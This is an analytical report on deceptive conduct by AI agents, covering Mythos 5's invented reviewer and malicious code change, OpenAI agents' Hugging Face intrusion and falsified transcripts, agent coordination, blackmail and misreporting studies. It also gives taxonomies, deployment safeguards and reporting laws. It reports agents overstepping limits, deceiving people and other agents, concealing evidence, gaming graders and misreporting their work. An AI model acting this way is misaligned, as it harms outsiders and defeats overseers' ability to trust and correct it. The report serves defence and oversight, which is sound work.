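The evidence that blocked tasks encourage misconduct is stronger. The tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed were overwhelmingly ones that no model had solved, and Anthropic's research model reliably gave up when it could do so without penalty. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the Hugging Face incident. Of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed, 11 asked for it on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, the first within about a minute. When the set-up listed a mirror (a copy of another server) instead of the board, none of 70 agents posted anything, which suggests what agents could see and reach also mattered.

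Impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior, because AISI says that in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. AISI's later simulations can't show how much difficulty contributed, because every scenario begins after earlier attempts have failed. A fair test would give the same agents solvable and unsolvable versions of one task and count the attacks in each.

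Internet access let the agents reach outsiders, but it doesn't explain why they did. Agents in 112 of AISI's 122 runs had the same access and did nothing unsanctioned with it. OpenAI meant its agents to have no access, and they reached the internet anyway. Similarly, a live monitor might have cut the attack short, but the lack of one doesn't explain why the agent began it.

The missing prohibition probably mattered, though less than AISI might have hoped. Anthropic's reminders about scope worked well right after they were given, but much less well a few steps later. AISI's blunt order not to attack prevented attacks in most runs, but not all. Neither experiment shows whether a one-line prohibition at the start of the July prompt would still have worked about thirty hours into a task.

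Willison blames the combination of open internet access and missing filters. He is right that AISI should have foreseen trouble, and Anthropic's tests suggest that working classifiers would have blocked attacks of this kind. But these conditions don't explain why some models behaved differently from others. Järviniemi and colleagues switched off the classifiers for all eight models in their simulations, and some never tried to deliver malicious code. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" is therefore incomplete, because some systems asked to hack a practice network don't go on to attack strangers. The newer models may have held back because they suspected a test, but even then they understood what their testers would object to.

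### Why recorded reasoning does not settle the question

Most of the evidence about what the agents believed is text that the models produced, which can omit the considerations that led to an action. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a training episode in which an earlier Anthropic model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. AISI's study of cheating likewise found many cases in which the written reasoning gave no hint of anything unauthorised.

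The text can also include reasons that had little influence on the action. GPT-6 Astra often attacked while expressing serious doubt about whether its targets were real, and described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) warns that the model may have used the idea of a simulation to justify attacks that had another cause. The results for Mythos 5 suggest something similar, since changing what it said about the maintainer often didn't change its behaviour.

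Questioning a model afterwards doesn't reliably show what it believed. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When Anthropic challenged such admissions of possible harm, the model withdrew them in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Anthropic points out that if two answers are contradictory, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs.

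The results also depend on small changes in wording. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the models were instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually do better, but for now their output is ambiguous too. Anthropic's tools sometimes described Mythos 5 as "building a justification for continuing" while it answered questions. That could reveal a hidden motive, or it could just describe the answer, which was an argument for continuing. Anthropic says that in practice it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

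The text is still worth reading, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it. It deserves most weight where the agent states a purpose that fits its next action and nothing else explains that action well, as with the plan to delay Brandt's comment so that it would seem independent. It deserves much less weight where the agent is excusing what it is about to do.

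### The same risk, different remedies

The harm to outsiders depends on what an agent can do and reach, not on what it believes. Demir would have spent the same time arguing with a fictitious engineer whether or not the agent thought Demir was real. Mythos 5 believed that the security company whose database it entered was scripted, but that belief did not help the company. The explanations for the agents' behavior also give outsiders little reason to expect fewer incidents. If agents deceive to get past obstacles, any difficult task could lead to deception. If the cause is vague requests, people make them all the time, and if it is missing safeguards, somebody will always run a model without them.

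Misconduct that a model regards as role-play is still a concern, because models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, a company running a million tasks would see such signs thousands of times. The researchers therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says the test is simulated.

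The choice of remedy depends on the explanation. If agents misread vague requests, operators should write better instructions, state who is off-limits, and repeat the limits before dangerous steps. This takes little effort and has been shown to help. Schneier agrees that a better prompt might have prevented this deception, but says of the general problem that "there's no way to do this universally", because nobody can list every unwanted way of fulfilling a request.

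If agents reason their way past limits they understand, developers have to change the training. Such reasoning seems to be the main problem in the July incidents, and it's the hardest to fix. Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of such behaviour and still can't. They also can't easily tell when they have succeeded, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. If role-play is part of the problem, training should also teach models to treat a target as real until they have good evidence that it isn't.

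Containment, by contrast, works even when an agent's motive is unknown. A sealed network would have protected the maintainer whether the agent meant to deceive, was playing a role or was following its instructions too literally. Testers should start with containment, as AISI has. It is less useful in ordinary work, where an agent that answers a company's email has to be able to write to strangers. Its operator can limit what it sends and check messages before they go out, but can't cut it off from everyone it might deceive.

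## How the categories relate to one another

The table compares the main public cases across the seven categories, to help operators who can't cut an agent off from other people decide what to watch for. "Present" includes failed attempts. "Absent" means the published accounts describe nothing of the kind, and "unclear" means the evidence is missing or the act only partly fits the definition.

| Case | False identity | Social engineering | Supply-chain attack | Evidence concealment | Misreporting | Coercion | Coordination |
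| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on myNetwork (AISI's test) | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Shared login details (AISI's test) | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Malicious package (Anthropic's test) | Unclear | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Other intrusions disclosed in July and September (Anthropic's tests) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
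| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI's test) | Unclear | Unclear | Present | Present | Unclear | Absent | Present |
| Cheating on capture-the-flag tasks (AISI's study) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Invented interview answers (real use) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Experiment sabotaged by Gemini 3.1 Pro (simulation) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Present | Absent | Absent |
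| GPT-4's insider trade (simulation) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker (test) | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Blackmail study (simulation) | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Document retrieval at MegaCorp (simulation) | Unclear | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
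| Article about Scott Shambaugh (real use) | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent |
| Ash's claims to have deleted data (live experiment) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent |

The Hugging Face row includes a supply-chain attack because of what the agents did inside OpenAI. They built versions of their target programs that were easier to attack and apparently got them into the internal software store. They then tried to make the store deliver these versions instead of the originals, though Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed.

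### What recurs

Misreporting is clearly present in four cases, more than any other category, and no other category is clearly present in those four. The agents that misled outsiders don't seem to have also misled their operators, but this may only reflect how the tests ended. Mythos 5 reached its text limit in AISI's test and its session timed out in Anthropic's, so it may have stopped before it could report on its work.

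False identity and social engineering are clearly present in the same two cases, probably because a persona is most useful when there is somebody to persuade. Several of the unclear cases involve software instead of people. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, but the sign-up process was automated. The analyst agent at MegaCorp falsely identified itself to the company's wiki as an administrator.

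Coercion is clear only in the blackmail study, where the researchers had removed the milder options. Only one case involves an invented reviewer. Coordination appeared when many agents worked on the same tasks and had somewhere to leave messages.

The row for Anthropic's other intrusions is empty. It covers two of the three incidents that the company disclosed in July and a fourth that it disclosed in September. In one of the July incidents, Opus 4.7 took credentials and user data without misleading anyone, unless logging in with stolen credentials counts as misleading a server. Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three disclosed in July. The categories are therefore a poor guide to how much harm an agent did.

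The table also can't show how common each kind of deception is. Companies and researchers decided which cases to publish, and some of the experiments were designed to provoke the behaviour they found.

### Why one episode falls under several categories

One incident can fall into several of the seven categories because they describe different kinds of things, just as one burglary can involve a crowbar, entry through a window and wiped fingerprints. A false identity is a tool, social engineering acts on a person, and a supply-chain attack is a route to a target. Concealment usually comes later in an incident. Misreporting depends on who the audience is. Coercion is a form of pressure, and coordination is an arrangement among agents.

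In AISI's test, the categories built on one another over 34.5 hours, according to the timeline Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent opened an account, submitted the code and wrote to the developers. It began concealing evidence only after Demir's public warning. A single act could also fall under several categories. The agent's comment as Lena Brandt used a false identity for social engineering, and its purpose was to get the supply-chain attack accepted.

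Counting episodes by category therefore counts some of them more than once. The table contains 16 entries marked "present", but they come from only ten cases, and four of those entries come from the attack on myNetwork. A database that reported "two false identities, two cases of social engineering and three supply-chain attacks" would describe four events, though it would appear to describe seven. It is better to count each episode once and record the categories as its features.

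Agents usually conceal evidence to hide another harmful act, but concealment can also be the reason for the act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to make their flags look legitimate. Some had falsified entries in their transcripts before the attack began. Investigators who look for a cover-up only after finding some other harm would have missed this early warning.

Cheating can also be confused with deception, although an agent can break a task's rules openly. CyberScoop wrote in its caption for a chart from AISI's study that all the models "demonstrated some level of deception", but AISI had defined cheating by the rules a model broke, not by whether it misled anyone.

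### One attack in three published taxonomies

*AI Deception*, the 2025 survey, divides deception differently, into three classes ordered by how difficult they are to oversee. Behavioural signalling covers misleading words and visible actions, such as bluffing or flattery. Internal process deception is a mismatch between how a system reaches a decision and how it appears to reach it. In goal-environment deception, the system manipulates its surroundings or other agents, for example through secret collusion.

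Barton Whaley proposed a much older scheme in his 1982 work on military deception. He separated hiding the real from showing the false. People hide something real by masking it so nobody notices it, repackaging it as something else, or dazzling an observer with confusing signals. They show something false by mimicking a real thing, inventing a new one, or using a decoy to draw attention elsewhere.

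The third scheme is meant for security teams. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list 19 objectives an attacker might have, with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They assign each technique to one objective but acknowledge that many techniques serve several.

The attack on myNetwork fits into each scheme roughly as follows.

| Part of the attack | Survey's class | Whaley's type | Nearest Cisco entry |
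| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful code inside an apparent bug fix | Behavioural signalling | Repackaging (hiding) | Supply chain compromise |
| Invented reviewer | Behavioural signalling | Inventing (showing) | Masquerading |
| Code replaced after the warning | Goal-environment | Masking (hiding) | Detection evasion |
| Hidden instructions for Claude Code | Goal-environment | Masking (hiding) | Indirect prompt injection |
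| False notice of approval for the next agent | Goal-environment | Inventing (showing) | Trusted agent spoofing |

Of the three schemes, only the survey's has a place for misleading reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly gave bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was fictional. If those arguments were not its real reasons for continuing, they belong under internal process deception, although nobody has established that they were deceptive. This class matters because people and monitoring systems rely on recorded reasoning. The survey's other two classes are too broad to separate the parts of this attack well. For example, behavioural signalling covers both an invented reviewer and a flattering chatbot, although only the reviewer could have helped get malware into a program.

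Whaley's division is better at showing what a checker has to look for. A checker can find something hidden by examining the object itself, as Demir did when he read the code, but exposing an invention takes independent evidence, such as evidence of whether a reviewer exists. In this case, reading the code dealt with both problems, because Brandt's comment could mislead only people who accepted it instead of checking the code themselves.

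*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies Whaley's types to AI agents in a version of Among Us, where two hidden imposters try to kill the other six players without being voted out. From 48 game records, the researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act. Under Whaley's division, 14 of these show something false and nine hide something real. Camouflage, such as pretending to do an ordinary player's tasks, distinguished the winning models from the losing ones most clearly. This suggests that monitoring only an agent's statements would miss some of its most effective deception. Because the game rewards deception, the result doesn't show that agents deceive on their own initiative.

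Coercion and coordination do not fit naturally into Whaley's scheme, because a true threat or an open message between agents neither hides anything real nor shows anything false. The scheme also does not record who was deceived.

Cisco's scheme is the most practical, because its detailed entries suggest specific things to test. It covers credential theft, which the seven categories leave out, so it could classify the intrusions in the empty row. It also lists tampering with forensic records among the threats to AI supply chains. It works less well here because it assumes an attacker. Its objectives are meant to explain why somebody attacked, but Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task that AISI had given it. Goal hijacking doesn't fit either, because nobody had changed the agent's goal. The scheme lists social engineering under misuse, which implies that somebody asked for it. It also has no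 obvious place for a coding agent that falsely reports passing tests. The nearest entry is probably "Hallucinations / Misinformation", which would group a deliberate lie with an innocent error.

### Who or what the agent deceives

None of the three taxonomies is organised around the target, although the target largely determines who could discover the deception.

Bystanders such as Demir and the TaskRabbit worker have the least evidence. They can inspect only what the agent sends them, not its logs or instructions, and they may not know that they are dealing with an AI. The agent's operators usually have much more evidence. They can compare the agent's report with the commands it ran, as the study of real programming sessions did.

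Automated graders can evaluate only what their designers give them. OpenAI's agents showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. One wrote in its reasoning, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A false pass can also mislead people who never read the transcript. *AI Deception* argues that cheating on a grader becomes deception when developers take the high score as evidence of an ability the model lacks.

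Other AI systems are easy to overlook as targets of social engineering, because the term usually refers to deceiving people. In AISI's test, the agent planted instructions for Claude Code and left a false notice for the next agent. At MegaCorp, one agent invented an angry board to get another agent to break into the wiki. The organisers among OpenAI's agents pressed others to risk their own tasks, and one appealed to a promise: "please honor commit".

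Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested how well that kind of appeal works on an AI. One agent had to prepare a short briefing on a fictional event or resource, and a second agent was assigned to mislead it. The first agent had agreed to prepare a draft and have the evidence checked, but its user had not approved publication. The second agent then asked it to release the briefing. In half of the main comparison, the second agent asked the first to judge the proposal on its merits, and in the other half it cited the earlier agreement as a reason to comply. The evidence and the user's permissions were the same in both halves.

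| What came before the request for release | Runs in which the recipient requested unauthorised release |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier agreement, with the proposal judged on its merits | 26 of 60 |
| Earlier agreement, cited as a reason to comply | 58 of 60 |
| Acknowledgement of a message, without an agreement | 4 of 60 |
| No earlier exchange | 60 of 60 |

Citing the agreement changed the outcome in 32 of the 60 matched pairs, always towards an unauthorised request. The recipient had treated a promise to help with a draft as permission to publish it. It had not believed a false claim about the event, since its facts were correct in every run of both versions.

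The other two rows make the result harder to interpret. Recipients with no earlier exchange requested unauthorised release every time, so the agreement may have made recipients more careful until the misleading agent exploited it. Boots warns that this comparison can't isolate the agreement's effect, because the earlier conversations differed in other ways. The low figure for recipients that only acknowledged a message isn't evidence of caution, because they never asked for the required research or checks, and 38 of the 60 marked claims as verified without adequate support.

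Claiming authority made no measurable difference. When a record was missing, recipients never marked the claim as verified, whether or not the other agent called itself the verification coordinator. When permission was missing, they requested the forbidden action every time, with or without that title. The second result leaves open whether claiming authority would influence a more careful agent.

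Boots also tested safeguards in 80 further matched sets of runs. All the agents had genuine, verified identities, yet recipients made unauthorised requests in 47.5% of the attacks. Showing recipients where each report came from raised the figure to 76.25%, and Boots could not establish why. Giving them trusted checks of the evidence and instructions to compare each action with the user's permissions lowered the figure to 15%. With these checks, recipients still completed all 80 legitimate tasks. Separate software blocked every unauthorised request before it took effect, whatever the recipient had decided.

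The study used one small model, Qwen3-4B, for every role and only two fictional tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger agents. The deception also wasn't autonomous, because Boots assigned the senders to mislead. Still, the study shows that an AI recipient can get its facts right, correctly identify the sender and still do something its user never allowed.

### Which distinctions matter for prevention

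The target of the deception matters most because it determines where a safeguard has to be. An operator can compare an agent's reports with logs, but that doesn't protect a stranger who receives a false email, so someone has to check the email before it is sent. When the target is another AI system, Boots's results suggest that proof of the sender's identity is not enough. Software outside the recipient should also check whether the user has permitted the action.

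Which defense works also depends on the route the deception takes. A careful reviewer can stop a malicious code change, but nobody reviews a package that machines install automatically. Isolating new software protects those machines but would not help a worker persuaded by a lie about a vision impairment.

An agent that can access the records of its own work may start falsifying them well before it does anything else wrong, so before the task begins, operators need to set up a copy that the agent can't access.

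Other distinctions mainly help people describe what happened. Reading the code protects a maintainer from Lena Brandt whether Brandt's comment counts as a false identity, social engineering or both. Whether a blackmail message uses a real affair or an invented one matters when defining deception, but a monitor should stop the message in either case.

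## Using the categories to assess the risk of deploying an agent

Before a company deploys an agent, it can ask five questions about each of the seven categories: what access the agent would need, whom it could harm, what would stop it, what would reveal it, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The company can list the agent's permissions in an afternoon, but nobody can yet reliably tell whether an agent is inclined to deceive people, so none of the questions depends on that.

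Suppose a software company has a coding agent fix bugs in the free libraries that its product relies on. The agent can propose changes to public projects and send email. One bug is holding up a release. The agent has submitted a fix, but the library's maintainer hasn't replied for a week. This is ordinary work, but like Mythos 5 in AISI's test, the agent faces an obstacle and can contact the person who could remove it.

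| Category | Access that makes it possible | Whom it could harm | What would stop it | What would reveal it | Whether the harm is reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False identity | Opening accounts or choosing its own name | Maintainers and other contributors | One labelled account; restricted network access | Sign-up attempts in network logs | Mostly, once the accounts are closed |
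| Social engineering | Sending email and posting comments | Anyone it can write to | Human approval of outside messages | Copies of what it sent; complaints | Partly, since people may already have acted |
| Supply-chain attack | Proposing code or publishing packages | Everyone who installs the software | Independent review; no permission to publish | Code review; registry scans | Partly, since stolen credentials may spread |
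| Evidence concealment | Changing its own logs or posts | The company, investigators and victims | Logs kept out of its reach | Differences between copies | Often not, if there is only one copy |
| Misreporting | Reporting on its own work | The company and its customers | Independent checks before anyone relies on the report | Comparing the report with the logs | Usually, if caught before release |
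| Coercion | Private information and a way to send messages | Employees and outsiders | No access to private mail; human approval of messages | The recipient; copies of messages | Not once a secret is out |
| Coordination | Storage or websites that other agents can use | Anyone the other agents can reach | Separate storage; restricted network access | Unexpected messages in shared places | Partly, since other agents may already have acted |

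The table also applies if an outsider hijacks the coding agent through prompt injection, which could happen because the agent has to read bug reports written by strangers. A hijacked agent would have the same access as one that deceived people on its own initiative.

### Working through the example

The company could start by letting the agent draft emails but having an employee approve each one before it is sent. The employee would need evidence for the claims in the email, as well as its text. Suppose the agent writes to the maintainer that two other companies have tested the fix. The email is polite and the claim is plausible, so an employee who checks only the tone will approve it. The employee would discover that the agent made the claim up by asking for the companies' names and the test results.

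Approval should also cover comments on public projects. The reviewer that Mythos 5 invented appeared in a public discussion, so a rule that covered only email would have missed it. Edits to earlier posts need approval too, because an agent can use them to hide what it first wrote. The company should also limit how many messages the agent can submit for approval, because an employee can carefully check five a day but probably not two hundred.

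The agent should have a single account on the code repository site, labelled as an AI and naming an employee whom maintainers can contact. The label doesn't stop the agent from opening another account without one. Restricting the agent's network access to the few sites it needs would keep it from signing up to most other services, but it needs the repository site for its work, so the company would have to watch for new sign-ups by the agent there.

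Someone other than the person waiting for the fix should review any code before it leaves the company. The project's maintainer will probably review it again, but the company shouldn't count that review as its own safeguard. AISI found that outsiders' caution had limited the damage in its test, and the maintainer in this example never agreed to protect anyone from the company's agent. The agent also doesn't need to publish packages, so it shouldn't have the credentials to publish them.

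Logs need more protection than companies usually give them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a potential adversary should regard its transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as critical to security. The company should copy every command and message, as it happens, to a separate system where the agent can add entries but can't change existing ones. The software that displays the logs also needs protection, because a compromised viewer can mislead an employee even when the log is accurate.

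An agent can keep acting long after an alert flags it. Rein links to OpenAI's account of an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after the review began, and an agent can send a lot of email in that time. A smaller company may have nobody on duty at night, so it should decide in advance which alerts pause the agent automatically.

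Restricting access can't prevent misreporting, because any agent that reports on its work can report falsely. The company can instead rerun the tests on a machine the agent doesn't control and compare the results with the agent's report.

Coercion and coordination are easier to deal with in this example. The agent needs its own mailbox but has no reason to read employees' mail, where it might find secrets. If the company runs several agents, each should have separate storage unless their work requires sharing, and someone should check what they share.

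The company can use the last column of the table to decide which risks to accept. If a harm is hard to reverse and only the agent's own restraint would prevent it, the company should remove the access that makes the harm possible. If the harm is easy to reverse and the company would notice it quickly, the company can reasonably accept more risk. By this standard, the agent can run tests unsupervised but should not email strangers without supervision, even if it has never sent a bad message.

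### What the published counts can tell the company

The company might also want to know how likely its agent is to do any of this. AISI's counts from July 2026 appear to show this. The ranges in the table below are 95% confidence intervals, which account for the small number of runs.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Range compatible with the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | About 11% to 35% |
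| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | About 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 0 of 44 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

The last row shows why a count of zero doesn't mean the risk is zero. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 44 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 6.6%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one incident, so 6.6% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, 6.8%.

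Even that bound applies only to the five models as a group. If each had about nine runs, the upper bound for any one of them would be about 28%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. AISI's counts are therefore no reason to think any one of the five is safe.

By the same formula, the company would need to run about 3,000 independent tests of its own without an incident to conclude with 95% confidence that its agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000. A pilot of 50 clean runs would rule out only rates above about 6%.

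AISI's figures don't estimate how often these models would deceive people in ordinary use. The cyber classifiers were off, the agents were trying to break into a network, and faulty prompts made some of the tasks look impossible. The company's coding agent would normally run with its filters on and have tasks it can complete, so it could deceive people much less often. But it might run for months instead of days, with less scrutiny, and read text written by people who want to hijack it.

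The runs were not independent either. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so an incident in one run could make an incident in another more likely. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the ranges in the table, and these nine incidents are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine unconnected incidents would be.

Anthropic's figures appear to support the opposite conclusion, but comparing them with AISI's reveals very little about the models because the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic's July review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's test was almost 5,000 times higher.

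AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted any action outside the scope of the test. Anthropic took the runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet and searched them for cases where the model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Many of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do harm. The figure also combines many models and tasks, and four of the six runs were attempts by one model at the same exercise.

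Anthropic's count was also incomplete, because the fourth incident brought the total to seven runs. The seventh run was not among the 141,006 runs, so dividing seven by that number would be wrong. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched later would be worse, because many of them had nothing to do with security tests.

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for break-ins, but it is a judgment by the company that sells the models, not a measured rate. It is less reassuring about misreporting, which researchers have already found in ordinary programming sessions.

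To estimate how often its own agent misbehaves, the company would have to record the number of tasks the agent performs and the number of incidents during those tasks.

### Finding the causes of an incident

If the coding agent does deceive a maintainer, the company will need to find out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation accident investigation, which traces a pilot's error back to conditions in the cockpit and decisions by the airline. The paper's framework sorts the causes of an incident into three groups.

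System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from task to task. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as a vague task, excessive access or a web page containing hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observed something, understood it, chose what to do or carried it out. They come last in the chain and usually result from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive error" describes visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

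The attack on myNetwork in AISI's test shows how this works.

| Group | Likely causes | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System factors | Cyber classifiers switched off; training that left the model willing to attack outsiders | Keep the classifiers on where possible; change the training |
| Contextual factors | Open internet access; a hard task; no instruction to leave strangers alone; a misleading link between the project and the practice network | Restrict the network; check that the task is solvable; state the limits |
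| Cognitive errors | Concluding from weak evidence that the project was part of the exercise; invalid reasons for treating its maintainer as simulated; choosing deception to get past a refusal | Monitor actions as well as reasoning; test the model in similar situations |

Each group of causes suggests a different remedy, to be applied by different people. AISI could close the network in a day, but only Anthropic could change the training. Sorting the causes also makes it harder to settle on the most convenient explanation. A developer might prefer to blame the test's open network, and a tester the model, but both causes belong in the table.

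The framework handles deliberate deception poorly, however. It classifies an agent's harmful choice as a flaw in decision-making, alongside forgetting a goal or misreading an instruction. Inventing the reviewer was a bad choice, but the agent had planned it. An investigator should record whether a false statement served a purpose, because better documentation might fix a misunderstanding but would do little to stop an agent from lying to achieve a goal.

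Ezell and colleagues also use the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, such as injury or damage to property. AISI found no evidence that its agents had caused any real-world harm, so the attack on myNetwork was probably a hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. The company should investigate hazards too, such as a lie that a maintainer happens to notice, because they can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

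Investigators need three kinds of information to identify the causes of an incident. Activity logs should include every input and output of the model and the software around it, with timestamps. System documentation should identify the exact version of the model and list recent changes. Tool records should show what the agent could do with each tool and how it got access. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted records in the incident report and keeping the full versions for investigators who ask for them.

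Their example of what happens without this information is a flaw that researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories described the flaw, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as an attack or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. The two failures would need different fixes.

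Logs can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements that theirs would not be kept at all. Deception is often discovered late, so the company in the example should keep its own records for longer, particularly for tasks involving contact with outsiders. It should weigh this against privacy, because the logs will contain other people's emails.

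### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A company that runs somebody else's model can examine the model's prompts and permissions but not its training. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July 2026, proposed that AI companies systematically track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and that outside researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones or at least review them in depth.

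According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive people and whether several agents colluded. They would also test whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, since an agent that told only one lie may not have needed to tell more.

METR also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to its source. They would look for training runs that had rewarded it, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of the training data, to see whether the behaviour went away.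 METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they did a narrower one.

No published investigation of the July incidents has had all of this access. The outside researchers at OpenAI could not run the main model. AISI had no access to Mythos 5's training, while Anthropic had that access but was investigating its own product.

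*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives another reason to investigate in depth. A harmful act doesn't prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intent, because the model may have had a harmless reason. The post argues that researchers found benign explanations in most published cases where they looked further into worrying behaviour. The first explanation of the July incidents was also unreliable, but partly in the other direction, since Anthropic's explanation became more worrying as the company investigated.

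Companies also still decide who investigates them. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony and can bring in outside experts such as METR. This would fix the main weakness of METR's proposal, which depends on companies agreeing to it. However, it would require legislation, and the agency would have to be able to recruit people with the necessary skills.

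### Which deceptive acts companies must report

The law requires very few of the acts in the table of categories to be reported. The main reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union apply to the developers of the most powerful models and focus on severe harm.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deception most likely to count | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Deceiving the developer to get round its controls or monitoring | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
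| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Reporting duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Deception that leads to serious harm, including some cyberattacks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. The fourth, the only one that mentions deception, applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it,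 and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

Mythos 5's invented reviewer almost certainly falls outside this definition, because the people it was meant to fool were not the model's developer. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI come closer to meeting it. The agents were trying to defeat a check they believed their developer had set up, during a test meant to measure hacking, not falsification of records. Whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe is open to argument. Outsiders may never learn what OpenAI decided, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without identifying details. Members of the public can also report incidents, so someone in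 Demir's position could file a report if they knew they had been arguing with an AI.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's definitions closely but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. That is little time to explain why an agent deceived someone. Anthropic took two months to conclude that its first explanation was wrong, so an early report may have to describe what the agent did without explaining why.

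In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets a deadline of two days for reporting the worst disruption of infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. Reports under the code should also include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, and a framework like that of Ezell and colleagues would help companies work these out. The code probably comes closest to covering an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, since it explicitly includes cyberattacks. But most of the agents in that case ran on an internal model, so it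 is less clear how the rules apply.

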